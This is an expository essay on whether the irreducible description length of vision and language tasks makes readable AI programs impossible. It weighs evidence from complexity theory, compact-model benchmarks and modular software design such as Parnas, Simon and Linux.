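# Modularity and hierarchical abstraction as an answer to irreducible description length

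## The length objection and the reply from modular software

Modularity means dividing a system into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Hierarchical abstraction builds large parts out of smaller ones, so people can describe the system at whatever level suits their question. Both ideas come from engineering, and large software could hardly exist without them. In AI safety, they come up in a dispute about legibility. Some researchers want a capable AI model to write a human-readable program to replace an opaque neural network. Critics answer that any program good enough to recognise images or use language would be too long to read. Defenders reply that operating systems are also too long to read, yet engineers understand them well enough to fix them.

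### Networks and readable programs

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. A network that labels photographs, for example, takes in a list of the pixels' brightness values. Each *neuron* in the first layer multiplies those values by its own *weights*, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. The first layer's activations are the input to the second layer, and so on up to the last layer, whose activations are scores for "cat", "dog" and the other labels. In a language model, the final scores are for possible next words. The weights, which make up nearly all of a network's *parameters*, stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations are recalculated each time. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives the example of an imaginary AI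 with three neurons, whose activations on material about cats average 0.8, 0 and 0.35.

Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them over a very large number of examples, in whatever direction improves the output, so nobody picks the weights by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) likens researchers at this stage to a gardener watching a tomato plant grow. Afterwards they can read every weight and record every activation, and still have little idea how the model will respond to a new prompt. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasted this with ordinary software in 2025. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to, but nobody can say precisely why a generative model makes the choices it does when it summarises a financial document.

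A readable program would bring back something like the first situation. Much of its appeal is that a person can check it without trusting its writer, as one can check a proof without trusting the mathematician. Segerie and Gédéon (2024), in *Constructability*, proposed building whole AI systems this way. Language models would write plain code, people and automatic tests would review each proposed addition, and only audited code would go into use. Their own trial was modest and did not yet produce plain code. They built a recogniser for one kind of flower out of very small networks, with separate ones for the petals and the central disk. It reached 76% accuracy on a test set where guessing would get 50%, while an ordinary small network got 92%.

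Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, came closer to the proposal. They had language models write short Python functions, each measuring one property of an input, and combined the functions in decision trees, which are branching sequences of tests. One function counts the loose ends of pen strokes in a handwritten digit, because a 5 has more of them than an 8. The best version got 96.9% of digits right, against 98.8% for a neural network, but decision trees on the raw pixels, with no written functions, already got 95.6%. Another program nearly matched the best existing detector at telling AI-written text from human text. Readability helped explain an error by a bird classifier that did badly on land birds placed against water. The functions behind the error had descriptions that mentioned vegetation, so Poesia and Sampaio could see that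 the answer depended on the background. But a single chess model used up to 50,000 lines of generated code, even though chess has only 64 squares and a few pages of rules.

### The objection

The *description length* of a program or model is the number of bits it takes to write it down. For a given task and level of accuracy, some program is the shortest that works. Call its length L, the *irreducible length* of the task. The objection then has three premises:

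1. Accurate vision or language takes a program of at least L bits, however clever the programmer.
2. L is far more than a person can read.
3. What a person cannot read in full, a person cannot understand.

If all three hold, nobody can understand a program that does these things accurately, whether a human or a machine wrote it.

Taken literally, the first premise is true by definition. It gets its force from the empirical claim that vision and language involve a great deal of detail that no short rule generates. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) is an early statement of this claim. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, even though the game can run in 255,168 different ways. Nobody has a compact set of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording expect that any short list would leave out rules that account for much of the skill. They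 think everyday knowledge is like this too. Balloons are rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones. No principle yields these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but the network's knowledge comes from the training data and is stored in the weights.

Recent experiments show the same split between tasks with rules and tasks without them. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that set every weight of small networks, built like language models, directly in code, with no training. On 13 tasks with exact answers, such as multiplication and finding a greatest common divisor, the strongest agent scored 100% in every run. It then shrank the networks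 from about 3,400 parameters to about 200 on average. On four language tasks, the networks stayed near 190,000 parameters and were much less accurate. On one of the four, they did worse than always giving the most common answer. The best program for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative has 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a crude rule for words like "not".

Goworek, Hickey and O'Reilly (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, found something similar with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The networks Astra wrote for a simple video game behaved like compiled programs, but its networks for handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy, while a simple classifier that compares each image with templates scored 82%. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) hypothesizes that the model first works out a symbolic solution and then expresses it as weights.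 This would explain both results, because the model would do well where a symbolic solution exists.

None of this measures L. If someone tries to write a short, accurate program and fails, that shows only that they didn't find one in that setting. Poesia and Sampaio's functions did far better on handwritten digits than Astra's weights.

The second premise looks safe given the size of current models. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from 2026 whose weights anyone can download, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare files of this size with the explanation people want, which is about a paragraph, or under a kilobyte. The files are more than a billion times larger. But a model's file size is only an upper bound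 on L, because a much shorter program might also work. Lillicrap and Kording say that people appear to know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A megabyte is roughly the text of a long novel, and a terabyte is a million times that, so it matters a great deal where L falls between the two.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also give an argument that doesn't depend on file size. If a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, they write, that might suggest that the model itself could be far simpler and more efficient. By the same reasoning, if no much simpler model would do the job, no short explanation captures everything the model does. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

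This seems right for explanations complete enough to rebuild the model from. It applies much less to an explanation that answers a single question, such as why a classifier mistook this land bird for a water bird.

One of Mehta and colleagues' results looks like a counterexample even to the stronger claim. They had a language model describe each finished network in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session rebuild the network from that text. The rebuilt language networks lost only about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on average. Since 200 words cannot list 1,515 word patterns, the rebuilding model presumably supplied the vocabulary from what it already knew. If so, the short text is a sufficient description only for a reader who already has that knowledge. The result doesn't refute the objection, but it does show that the length of a system can differ from the amount a given reader has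 to read.

The third premise has the least support. Lillicrap and Kording say that compactness is necessary for meaningful understanding "at least so far", and allow that people may yet find ways to reason about non-compact systems. They are reporting how people have come to understand systems in machine learning, which is some evidence for a general law but doesn't establish one.

### The reply

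Software is the obvious place to look for systems that people can understand despite their length. Segerie and Gédéon put Apple's macOS at 100 million lines of code. They also estimate that a person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million concepts, which at ten lines each also comes to 100 million lines. This estimate is generous because it allows no time for sleep. They meant it as a reason to think that AI could write human-level knowledge out as plain code, but in making it they more or less grant the first two premises, since nobody is going to read 100 million lines.

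Engineers rely on modules instead of reading the whole system. A *module* is a part of a system that others can use through its *interface*, which consists of the inputs, outputs and promised behaviour they may rely on. When a word processor saves a document, it passes a file name and some data to the operating system and gets back either success or an error. The operating system may then run thousands of lines of code to choose where on the disk to put the data. A programmer looking for a bug in the word processor's spelling checker reads none of those lines. The *reading length* of a question is the amount of text a person has to read to answer it, and for this question it is a tiny fraction of the system's description length. The reply therefore does not dispute the first two premises but denies the third. It holds that understanding depends on reading length, which can stay short even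 when the system's full description grows very long. Linux, the open-source operating system, is the usual example.

Defenders can extend the point to AI with a comparison by Chris Olah, who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) likens a network's parameters to a compiled program, the machine instructions a computer produces by translating programmers' readable code. The network's architecture corresponds to the processor that runs the instructions, and its activations correspond to the program's memory. In Olah's account, each parameter describes how earlier activations affect later ones.

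Olah hopes that neural networks can be understood even though they have too many possible inputs to check one by one. Even an image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30. Programs can also have too many inputs to check, but people understand them because the code is a finite description that does not grow with the number of possible inputs. A network's parameters are a finite description too. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and Olah says "we're often able to eventually understand them".

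The reply depends heavily on that sentence, which Olah offers as an intuition, with no worked case. The "we" in it also refers to a large group of people, each of whom understands a piece of an operating system, whereas the objection is about what one person can read.

Olah also doesn't think modularity is what makes programs understandable in the first place. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but one whose memory didn't divide into variables with coherent meanings would be, in Olah's word, "terrifying". The counterpart of a variable in a network is a *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations (the three numbers for cats above define such a direction). Olah thinks understandable features make it possible to understand a network, and modules may then make it easier. Someone who relies on the operating-system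 comparison therefore needs understandable features as well as modules.

For the reply to work for AI, at least four things have to be true:

1. The task divides into parts. Segerie and Gédéon name a version of this as the crux of their own proposal: whether general, human-like performance needs densely connected networks, or whether something more modular would do. Hendrycks and Hiscott lean the other way, and describe AI models as complex systems with countless weak connections among huge numbers of components.
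2. The parts are separable, reused and readable. A *separable* part is one that an engineer can remove or change while other functions stay intact. A *reused* part does the same job in many different tasks, so a reader has to learn it only once. A part is *readable* if a person who examines it and its interface can then state its behaviour correctly. These can come apart. Many of Poesia and Sampaio's functions are easy to read, but each one works directly from the raw input and none builds on another, which they list as a limitation.
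3. The interfaces are much shorter than the insides. If it takes almost as long to say what a part does as to print its code, the division saves the reader nothing.
4. Facts about the parts settle the questions people ask about the whole. A hospital would want to know whether a program that gives medical advice could ever recommend a useless remedy, and clear accounts of each part may or may not add up to an answer, particularly in the rare cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott say any compressed explanation loses.

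These conditions need separate treatment because a system could meet some and fail others, and the evidence on each comes from different sources. How much the reply relies on them depends first on how large L is.

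## How much information vision and language tasks require

The objection holds only if L, the irreducible length of a task, is far more than anyone could read. Mathematicians have studied a closely related quantity, *Kolmogorov complexity*, since the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. A million repetitions of 01 have a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A record of two million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter that runs programs from one language in the other.

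### The shortest program for a task

Recognising images is not a matter of printing one fixed string, and nobody expects perfect answers. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, therefore adapt the idea to tasks. In their definition, a task T consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring answers. If the task is grade-school maths, an input might ask how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, and the answer "five" scores 1. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The *task complexity* is then:

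C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

Let L(δ) be the length of the shortest program that performs a vision task with an accuracy of at least δ. L(δ) never decreases as δ rises, because any program that is at least 90% accurate is also at least 80% accurate. The description length of vision therefore depends on the accuracy required, and anyone who claims it is too long has to specify that accuracy.

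Vergara-Browne and colleagues also define C(T, δ | θ), the length of the shortest program when it can call a trained model whose weights θ don't count towards the length. They defined it to test the idea that a language model learns nearly everything in *pre-training*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and that later training mostly brings this knowledge out. If so, a short program should be enough to make a pre-trained model good at a task.

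They looked for such programs in three ways: putting worked examples in the model's prompt, training the model a little further on a few examples, and adding a small set of extra weights. They used the model to compress the examples, so text the model predicts well takes few bits. None of their three pre-trained models got more than 29.6% right unaided on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The 32-billion-parameter model Olmo3 got 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) and 78.4% with one of about 151 kilobytes.

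If those 151 kilobytes were ordinary code, they would come to about 3,800 lines, which a patient person could read. But the reader would not learn how to solve word problems, because the program hands each problem to a model whose weights take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove an inequality that puts the weights back in:

C(T, δ) ≤ C(T, δ | θ) + K(θ) + a constant

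Here K(θ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights. The proof is to write a program that first reproduces θ and then runs the short program on it. For Olmo3, the 151 kilobytes are negligible compared with K(θ), unless somebody finds a way to compress the weights far better than zip, which saves about a fifth.

Their other results suggest that programs can be shorter when the model's weights already hold more of what the task needs. When they gave their programs a 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 with random weights, nothing they tried got above 1.1% on GSM8K. With the pre-trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model's own weights. After SmolLM3's later training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped, though that training included GSM8K's practice questions, which may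 account for part of the change. Similarly, Mehta and colleagues' 200-word descriptions of networks were enough only for a reader who already had the vocabulary.

### What a short explanation has to get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to argue that an explanation shorter than a model must misdescribe it. Rao treats the model f and the explanation g as functions from inputs to outputs. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f on every input. Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, f and g differ on at least one input.

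To prove this, suppose g gives the same output as f on every input. Then f and g are the same function, so the shortest program for g is also a program for f. K(f) is therefore no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one disagreement. Suppose g is a twenty-line program that sorts images of 100 black-or-white pixels into two classes, and we reverse its answer on 100 billion images chosen at random from the roughly 10^30 possible. A program for the altered function almost certainly needs most of a terabyte, because it has to record which images are the exceptions. Yet g still agrees with the altered function on all but about one image in 10^19.

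Real classifiers may be nothing like this. Their exceptions could fall on common photographs, or on the rare cases that matter most. The theorem doesn't determine where they fall, so we have to measure the average error on realistic inputs, which δ measures in task complexity.

Rao also defines a function as interpretable if its shortest program has at most k bits, where k stands for a person's capacity to understand. It follows almost automatically that no interpretable explanation exactly matches a complex model, since a complex model is defined as one whose shortest program is long. Rao then argues that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error all at once. This theorem depends on the same definition, so it can't be used against someone who rejects the definition because they think people can understand a system without reading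 all of it.

Short programs can also be hard to interpret. A zip file is shorter than the document inside it and much harder to read. The shortest program for a job is likely to be hard to read in the same way, because clear names, comments and repeated patterns all add length that a shorter program could avoid.

Rao's comparison of local and global explanations is more helpful. A global explanation has to match the model everywhere, while a local one only has to match it near a chosen input. For any given length, the best local explanation is at least as accurate as the best global one, because the global one also applies locally. The difference can be very large for a smooth function, one whose output cannot change faster than some fixed rate. Rao describes such a function globally by dividing the space of inputs into a grid and recording one output per cell. With ten divisions along each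 dimension, a function of two numbers needs 100 cells and a function of 100 numbers needs 10^100. These counts are upper bounds, since a cleverer description might be much shorter. In a neighbourhood so small that the output can't change by more than the permitted error, one recorded value is enough, however many inputs the function has.

Rao claims a similarly short description length for larger neighbourhoods. But the proof also divides these into cells and omits the bits needed to store the cells' values, so it works only for small neighbourhoods.

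Even there, the explanation is short and accurate but doesn't help someone who wants to know why an image got its label. The only recorded value is the model's own output, so for a photograph of a cat the explanation amounts to "images almost identical to this one also get the label 'cat'".

### How small working models get

No program can calculate L for every task. If a thousand-line program could calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of any string, someone could add a few lines that go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. The enlarged program would be far shorter than a billion bits, but by definition no program that short can print that string. So the thousand-line program cannot exist, and the same argument with a higher threshold rules out longer ones. Printing a given string is itself a task, so task complexity is uncomputable too.

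It is also impossible to prove that L is large. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that any formal system of mathematics has a ceiling above which it cannot prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this ceiling is often no more than a few thousand bits, or about a dozen lines of code. The limit also applies to any benchmark with a fixed list of questions and answers. A program could look the answers up, so a proof that the benchmark needs a long program would also prove that the list is complex. The claim that vision and language need very long programs therefore has to rest on experience with smaller models, where attempts to cut size have repeatedly reduced accuracy.

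Every working model gives an upper bound on L at the accuracy it reaches. For vision, the usual benchmark is ImageNet, where a program must sort photographs into 1,000 categories and guessing gets 0.1% right. SqueezeNet, a 2016 network that fitted into less than half a megabyte, matched the roughly 57% accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom. In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording estimated that ImageNet networks need at least about 100,000 adjustable numbers in practice.

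More recent small networks mostly get more accuracy out of a few megabytes. *CompressNAS* (2025) reports 71.6% accuracy for a network from the STResNet family with under 4 million parameters, though SqueezeNet slightly outscored one of the family's smaller members. *STResNet & STYOLO* (Sah and Kumar, 2026) reports 70.0% with 3.0 million parameters, 66.7% with 1.5 million and 58.8% with under a million. A survey, *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025), lists EfficientNet-Lite0 at 4.7 megabytes and 75.1%, and reports that storing each weight in one byte reduces accuracy only slightly, so a million parameters take up about a megabyte. Smaller networks with the same scores may well exist.

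For language, OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes an open contest to build the best text predictor that fits in 16 megabytes, including the training code. More than 1,000 people submitted more than 2,000 entries over eight weeks. Entries were scored by the average number of bits they needed to encode each 8-bit byte of unseen web text. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.22, and the best entries reached about 1.06. Training was limited to ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips, so 16 megabytes could probably hold a better predictor. Predicting web text is also very different from answering questions. The fully trained SmolLM3, which scores 82.8% on the math problems in GSM8K, takes about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

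If a line of code averages 40 bytes, one megabyte is 25,000 lines and 10 gigabytes is 250 million. The table converts the models' sizes to lines of code at that rate, counting one byte per parameter for STResNet.

| Model | Performance | Size | Equivalent in lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (2016) | about 57% on ImageNet | 0.5 MB | 12,500 |
| STResNet, under 1 million parameters | 58.8% on ImageNet | under 1 MB | under 25,000 |
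| STResNet, 3.0 million parameters | 70.0% on ImageNet | 3 MB | 75,000 |
| EfficientNet-Lite0 | 75.1% on ImageNet | 4.7 MB | 117,500 |
| Best Parameter Golf entries | 1.06 bits per byte of web text | 16 MB | 400,000 |
| SmolLM3, fully trained | 82.8% on GSM8K | 6 GB | 150 million |

No one could read these lines, because forty bytes of SqueezeNet are a few dozen compressed numbers. Lillicrap and Kording stress that people cannot understand compressed ImageNet networks in any meaningful sense. A readable program with the same accuracy might be many times longer, but nobody knows the ratio.

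Still, the objection seems weaker for vision than for language. Half a megabyte is the length of an ordinary novel, so at SqueezeNet's accuracy, people can't understand an image classifier mainly because the known short description is illegible, not because it is long. That accuracy is modest, and people recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object where ImageNet has 1,000, so a program with human-level vision would presumably be longer. For language, the known programs that can do useful work are as long as operating systems. SmolLM3's 150 million lines are more than the 100 million that Segerie and Gédéon gave for macOS, and Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would be 35 billion lines.

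However, file sizes probably overstate what language models have learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to encode a network without listing its weights. A sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network, the *student*, and the same random-number generator. The student generates a numbered series of possible training texts. The sender also has a *teacher*, a network further along in its training, and uses it to choose one text from the series. The sender transmits only that text's number. Both copies of the student then train on the text, so they stay identical, and the process repeats. When student and teacher make similar predictions, the chosen text is usually early in the series, so its number takes few bits. By the end, the receiver has the trained student without having received its weights or any real data.

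This method described language models in about one bit per parameter, while the best earlier methods needed up to four. Larger networks had shorter descriptions than smaller ones that predicted text equally well. In one comparison, the description shrank while the number of parameters grew a hundredfold, so parameter counts are a poor guide to L.

At one bit per parameter, a model with a billion parameters comes to 125 megabytes, or about 3 million lines. SmolLM3's weights presumably hold more information than that each, because its pre-training used more than 2,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, while Qiu and colleagues trained their models on 20.

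These lengths are still upper bounds, since the messages include things that the student learned and later forgot. Qiu and colleagues mostly calculate the length without producing the messages, because finding the right texts can take impossibly long. The messages would be even harder to read than a list of weights, because their numbers mean nothing until someone reruns the whole training.

### Computing time and epiplexity

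Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on how long a program may run. This matters a great deal for L, because a program that has to answer in seconds must store much of what a slower one could work out. A short program could play perfect chess by working through every possible game, but it would take far too long to finish. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, but its network takes up megabytes.

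Finzi and colleagues define a measure that includes the time limit. For a dataset X, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to data like X within the limit. They add the program's length to the number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions, which is log 1/P(X) on average. The *epiplexity* of the data is the length of the program with the lowest total, and the *time-bounded entropy* is the number of bits needed to encode the data using that program. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a one-line program that gives each side a 50% chance. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either, while English text has plenty of both.

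Searching through all programs is hopeless, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A network's *loss* is the number of bits it needs to encode the next token, given what it has learned so far. The loss starts high, falls as the network picks up patterns, and then flattens out. They treat the final level as noise that the network cannot predict, and the area between the curve and that level as the information it has absorbed:

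epiplexity ≈ the sum, over all training tokens, of (loss at the time − final loss)

If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over the first million tokens and then stays at 4, the area between the loss curve and the final loss is a triangle of 3 million bits, so the estimate is 375 kilobytes. Finzi and colleagues consider this method crude. Requential coding gives a more rigorous estimate, usually several times smaller, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in the same order.

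One experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how limited computation can force a program to be longer. Networks had to predict a row of cells many steps ahead. Each cell was on or off, and a simple rule set its next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Networks that had to answer directly improved with more computation, but their estimated program length also grew. Finzi and colleagues explain this growth by suggesting that the networks learned more and more of the patterns that travel along the row and collide. Networks that could write out the intermediate rows did worse on small computation budgets, but past a certain budget they suddenly improved and their estimated program length dropped sharply. They had probably learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly.

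Similarly, a short program might reproduce photographs and text by simulating the physics of the world they come from, given enough computation. Finzi and colleagues point out that no real observer could run such a program. This supports the objection, because even if the shortest program for vision is tiny, the shortest one anybody could use might still be huge.

Finzi and colleagues estimated that, with the same limit on computation, web text has the most epiplexity, chess games have less and a collection of small images has the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. They also used published trends in how loss falls with scale to estimate epiplexity for a trillion tokens, and language again had more than images. Converting the images into coarser codes raised their epiplexity considerably, probably because the networks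 could then learn more about what the pictures contained.

The ranking of text above images is based on predicting every pixel of an image, while a recogniser only has to give a label, so the ranking doesn't show that a language program must be longer than an image recogniser. A recogniser can ignore the exact texture of the grass behind a dog, but it has to encode which animals count as dogs, and pixels alone don't supply the names. Finzi and colleagues define a separate quantity for labelling, the length of the best program for predicting labels when the images are given, but the ranking doesn't use it.

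### Reading the training code

Lillicrap and Kording suggest reading a neural network's training code instead of the network itself. The code is about a hundred lines long, and researchers understand it well enough to teach it to students. Anyone who has it can build variations and predict some of their effects. Lillicrap and Kording likewise recommend that neuroscientists study how brains develop and learn, because the rules that govern these processes may be compact even if the resulting connections are not. The human genome, for instance, holds at most 6 billion bits of information, much of it redundant.

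This is good advice for building a better network, but it helps less with understanding what an existing network does. The same hundred lines of code produce one network from photographs of birds and another from X-rays. A reader with only the code couldn't tell which network they had, let alone why it gave one bird the wrong label.

The code determines the network only together with the training data and the random starting weights, and the data are far larger than the network. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put SmolLM3's pre-training text at 32 terabytes, more than 5,000 times the size of its weights. Lillicrap and Kording accept most of this and add that nobody would understand a training set by hearing its pictures and labels read out. Requential coding can replace the data with the much smaller amount of information that the student model needed. But at about one bit per parameter, that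 is still 125 megabytes for a billion-parameter model, compared with perhaps 4 kilobytes for the code.

AlphaZero is an exception because it generated its own training games. Its training code, the rules of chess and a random seed completely describe its network, and a programmer could read all of them. But reading them wouldn't explain why the network prefers one move to another. Running the code would take thousands of hours of training on specialised chips and would only reproduce the same unexplained weights.

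## How large software is divided, and how well people understand it

Engineers routinely repair operating systems without reading all of their code. Dividing a long program into small pieces does not by itself make this possible, because the pieces may depend on each other's internal details. Parnas (1972) showed this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* by dividing the same small program in two ways.

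### Hiding decisions

The program makes an index from a list of lines, such as book titles. It forms every *circular shift* of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. "War and Peace" also gives "and Peace War" and "Peace War and". The program then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order, so someone who remembers only "Peace" can find the title under P.

Parnas thought most programmers would make each step of the work a module. One module reads the lines into memory, another works out the shifts, a third sorts them, a fourth prints them, and a fifth runs the other four in order. But these modules share data directly in memory, so if the reading module packs four characters into each memory cell, the modules that use the text have to unpack them the same way.

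Parnas's alternative adds a line-storage module, the only one that handles the layout of the text in memory. Any other module that needs the third character of the second word of line 7 calls a function named CHAR with those three numbers and gets the character back. The shifting module offers a similar function for shifted lines. A programmer can use it as if the shifted lines were stored in memory, even if the module works out each character on request. Parnas called this principle *information hiding*, meaning that each module hides one design decision that the designers might later want to change.

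He listed five plausible changes to the program. The table shows which modules a programmer would have to alter under each division.

| Change | Division by steps | Division by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a different input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping all the lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Pack the characters differently | Every module | Line storage |
| Store the shifted lines themselves instead of an index to them | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
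| Sort on demand instead of all at once | Sorting, output | Sorting |

Parnas made a similar claim about reading. Under the division by steps, nobody can understand the output module without knowing something about the input, shifting and sorting modules, because the tables it reads make sense only to someone who knows how those modules work. He thought his own division avoided this, but he called that a "subjective judgment" and ran no experiment. He also found a mistake in his design, which was that one interface gave too much information. The shifting module's interface specified the order of the shifts, which its users didn't need. This ruled out a version that produced the shifts already sorted and so left the sorting module with nothing to do.

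The two divisions might produce the same machine code. Parnas pointed out that they differ in how people assign the work and describe it, and that a computer needs neither the assignments nor the descriptions to run the program. His division also made the program slow, because it called many small functions, so he suggested a tool that would paste their code in wherever it was needed. He accepted that the tool might make the separation between modules hard to see in the finished program. This complicates Olah's comparison between a network's parameters and a compiled program, because compiling can erase the divisions that made the source code readable. Someone who has only the compiled program may have to find or invent their own.

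Parnas also had some evidence on reuse. In an earlier project he had divided a language translator by hidden decisions, and the same division worked both for translating a whole program in advance and for translating it while it ran. Many of the routines needed only slight changes between the two. Parnas wrote that a conventional division into steps would not have worked for both, because the two kinds of translator take different steps.

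### Weak links between parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) gave a more general reason to expect complex things to have parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who each make watches of 1,000 parts and have to put down their work whenever a customer phones. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger group, and then joins ten of the larger groups into a watch.

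Suppose there is one chance in 100 of a phone call while either man is adding a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, and the probability of that is 0.99^1000, or about 44 in a million. Hora has 111 short jobs per watch (100 small groups, ten larger ones and the watch itself), and he gets through each without a call about nine times in ten. A call costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work on average, and Hora about five. Simon combined these figures:

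(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99^10 / 0.99^1000) ≈ (1/111) × 20 × 20,000 ≈ 4,000

By this estimate, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. The shortcut somewhat overstates Hora's advantage, because it counts only five parts for each of his attempts, although most of them succeed and use all ten. If we count every part each man fits, including those he refits, Tempus needs about 2.3 million and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of roughly 2,000. Simon's real subject was biological evolution, and he didn't want the number taken seriously there. He concluded that complex things appear much sooner if there are stable stages along the way.

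That explains why complex things might have parts, but not why the parts would help anyone understand them. To explain this, Simon used the idea of a *nearly decomposable* system, in which the links between the parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature.

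After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building, so a building with 50 rooms of 20 cubicles each needs 50 readings instead of 1,000. Simon gave two general rules for this behaviour. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and depends on them only in an aggregate way over long periods. For example, a room's temperature eventually depends on the average temperature next door, not on which cubicle there was warmest.

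Good interfaces separate software modules as thick walls separate rooms. Simon's second rule describes a common kind of software fault. For example, a module may fail to release a little memory each time another module calls it. It will work perfectly in a one-minute test, but after a week it may have used up the memory that every other program needs.

Near-decomposability is also a strong condition. Simon wrote that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems meet it, though many natural ones do. Some parts of a real system may have strong links to nearly everything. Simon's example was household consumption, which affects most industries in an economy. Named parts therefore don't guarantee that a system is nearly decomposable, and somebody has to check how strong the links are.

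### A file read in Linux

Linux is a *kernel*, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and shares it among programs. Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits* put its source at 41,605,120 lines on 1 November 2026. Of these, 31,417,938 were code, and the rest were comments and blank lines. The blogger sk found in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* that the counting tool Phoronix uses leaves out about two million lines that describe hardware.

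Most of this length is *drivers*, the code that operates particular devices. Leemhuis (2025), in *Zahlen, bitte! Linux*, counted about 25 million lines of drivers out of 39.8 million in January 2025, or about 63%. Another 4.4 million lines were for particular processor families, with only 493,010 for the family used in most PCs. Linux can load many drivers and other optional pieces as needed, and an ordinary desktop installation loads only about 5% of those available.

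The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines, according to sk. Much of it is computer-generated lists of the chips' control registers. Such lists made up a third of the changes in Linux 7.4, and Linus Torvalds, who created and still leads Linux, told developers to "just ignore the noise" (Larabel, 2026, *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements*).

To see how the layers fit together, suppose a photo viewer reads the first 4,096 bytes of a picture stored on a solid-state drive.

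1. **System call.** The viewer calls a function named `read` and supplies a number that stands for the open file, an address in its own memory, and the number of bytes it wants. The processor then switches from the viewer's code to the kernel's. The viewer gets back either a count of the bytes delivered or an error code, and all the later steps are hidden from it.
2. **Virtual file system.** A *file system* is a scheme for organising files on a disk, and Linux supports dozens of them. Each one supplies a table of functions for reading, writing and so on. The virtual file system finds the table that belongs to this file and calls its reading function. This hides from the code above which file system the disk uses.
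3. **File system.** The picture is on a disk organised by ext4, a common Linux file system. Its reading function first has the kernel look in the *page cache*, a store of recently used file contents in memory. If the bytes are there, the kernel copies them to the viewer and the job is done. If not, ext4 works out which numbered blocks on the disk hold them. The cache hides whether the disk was involved at all, and ext4 hides where on the disk the file is.
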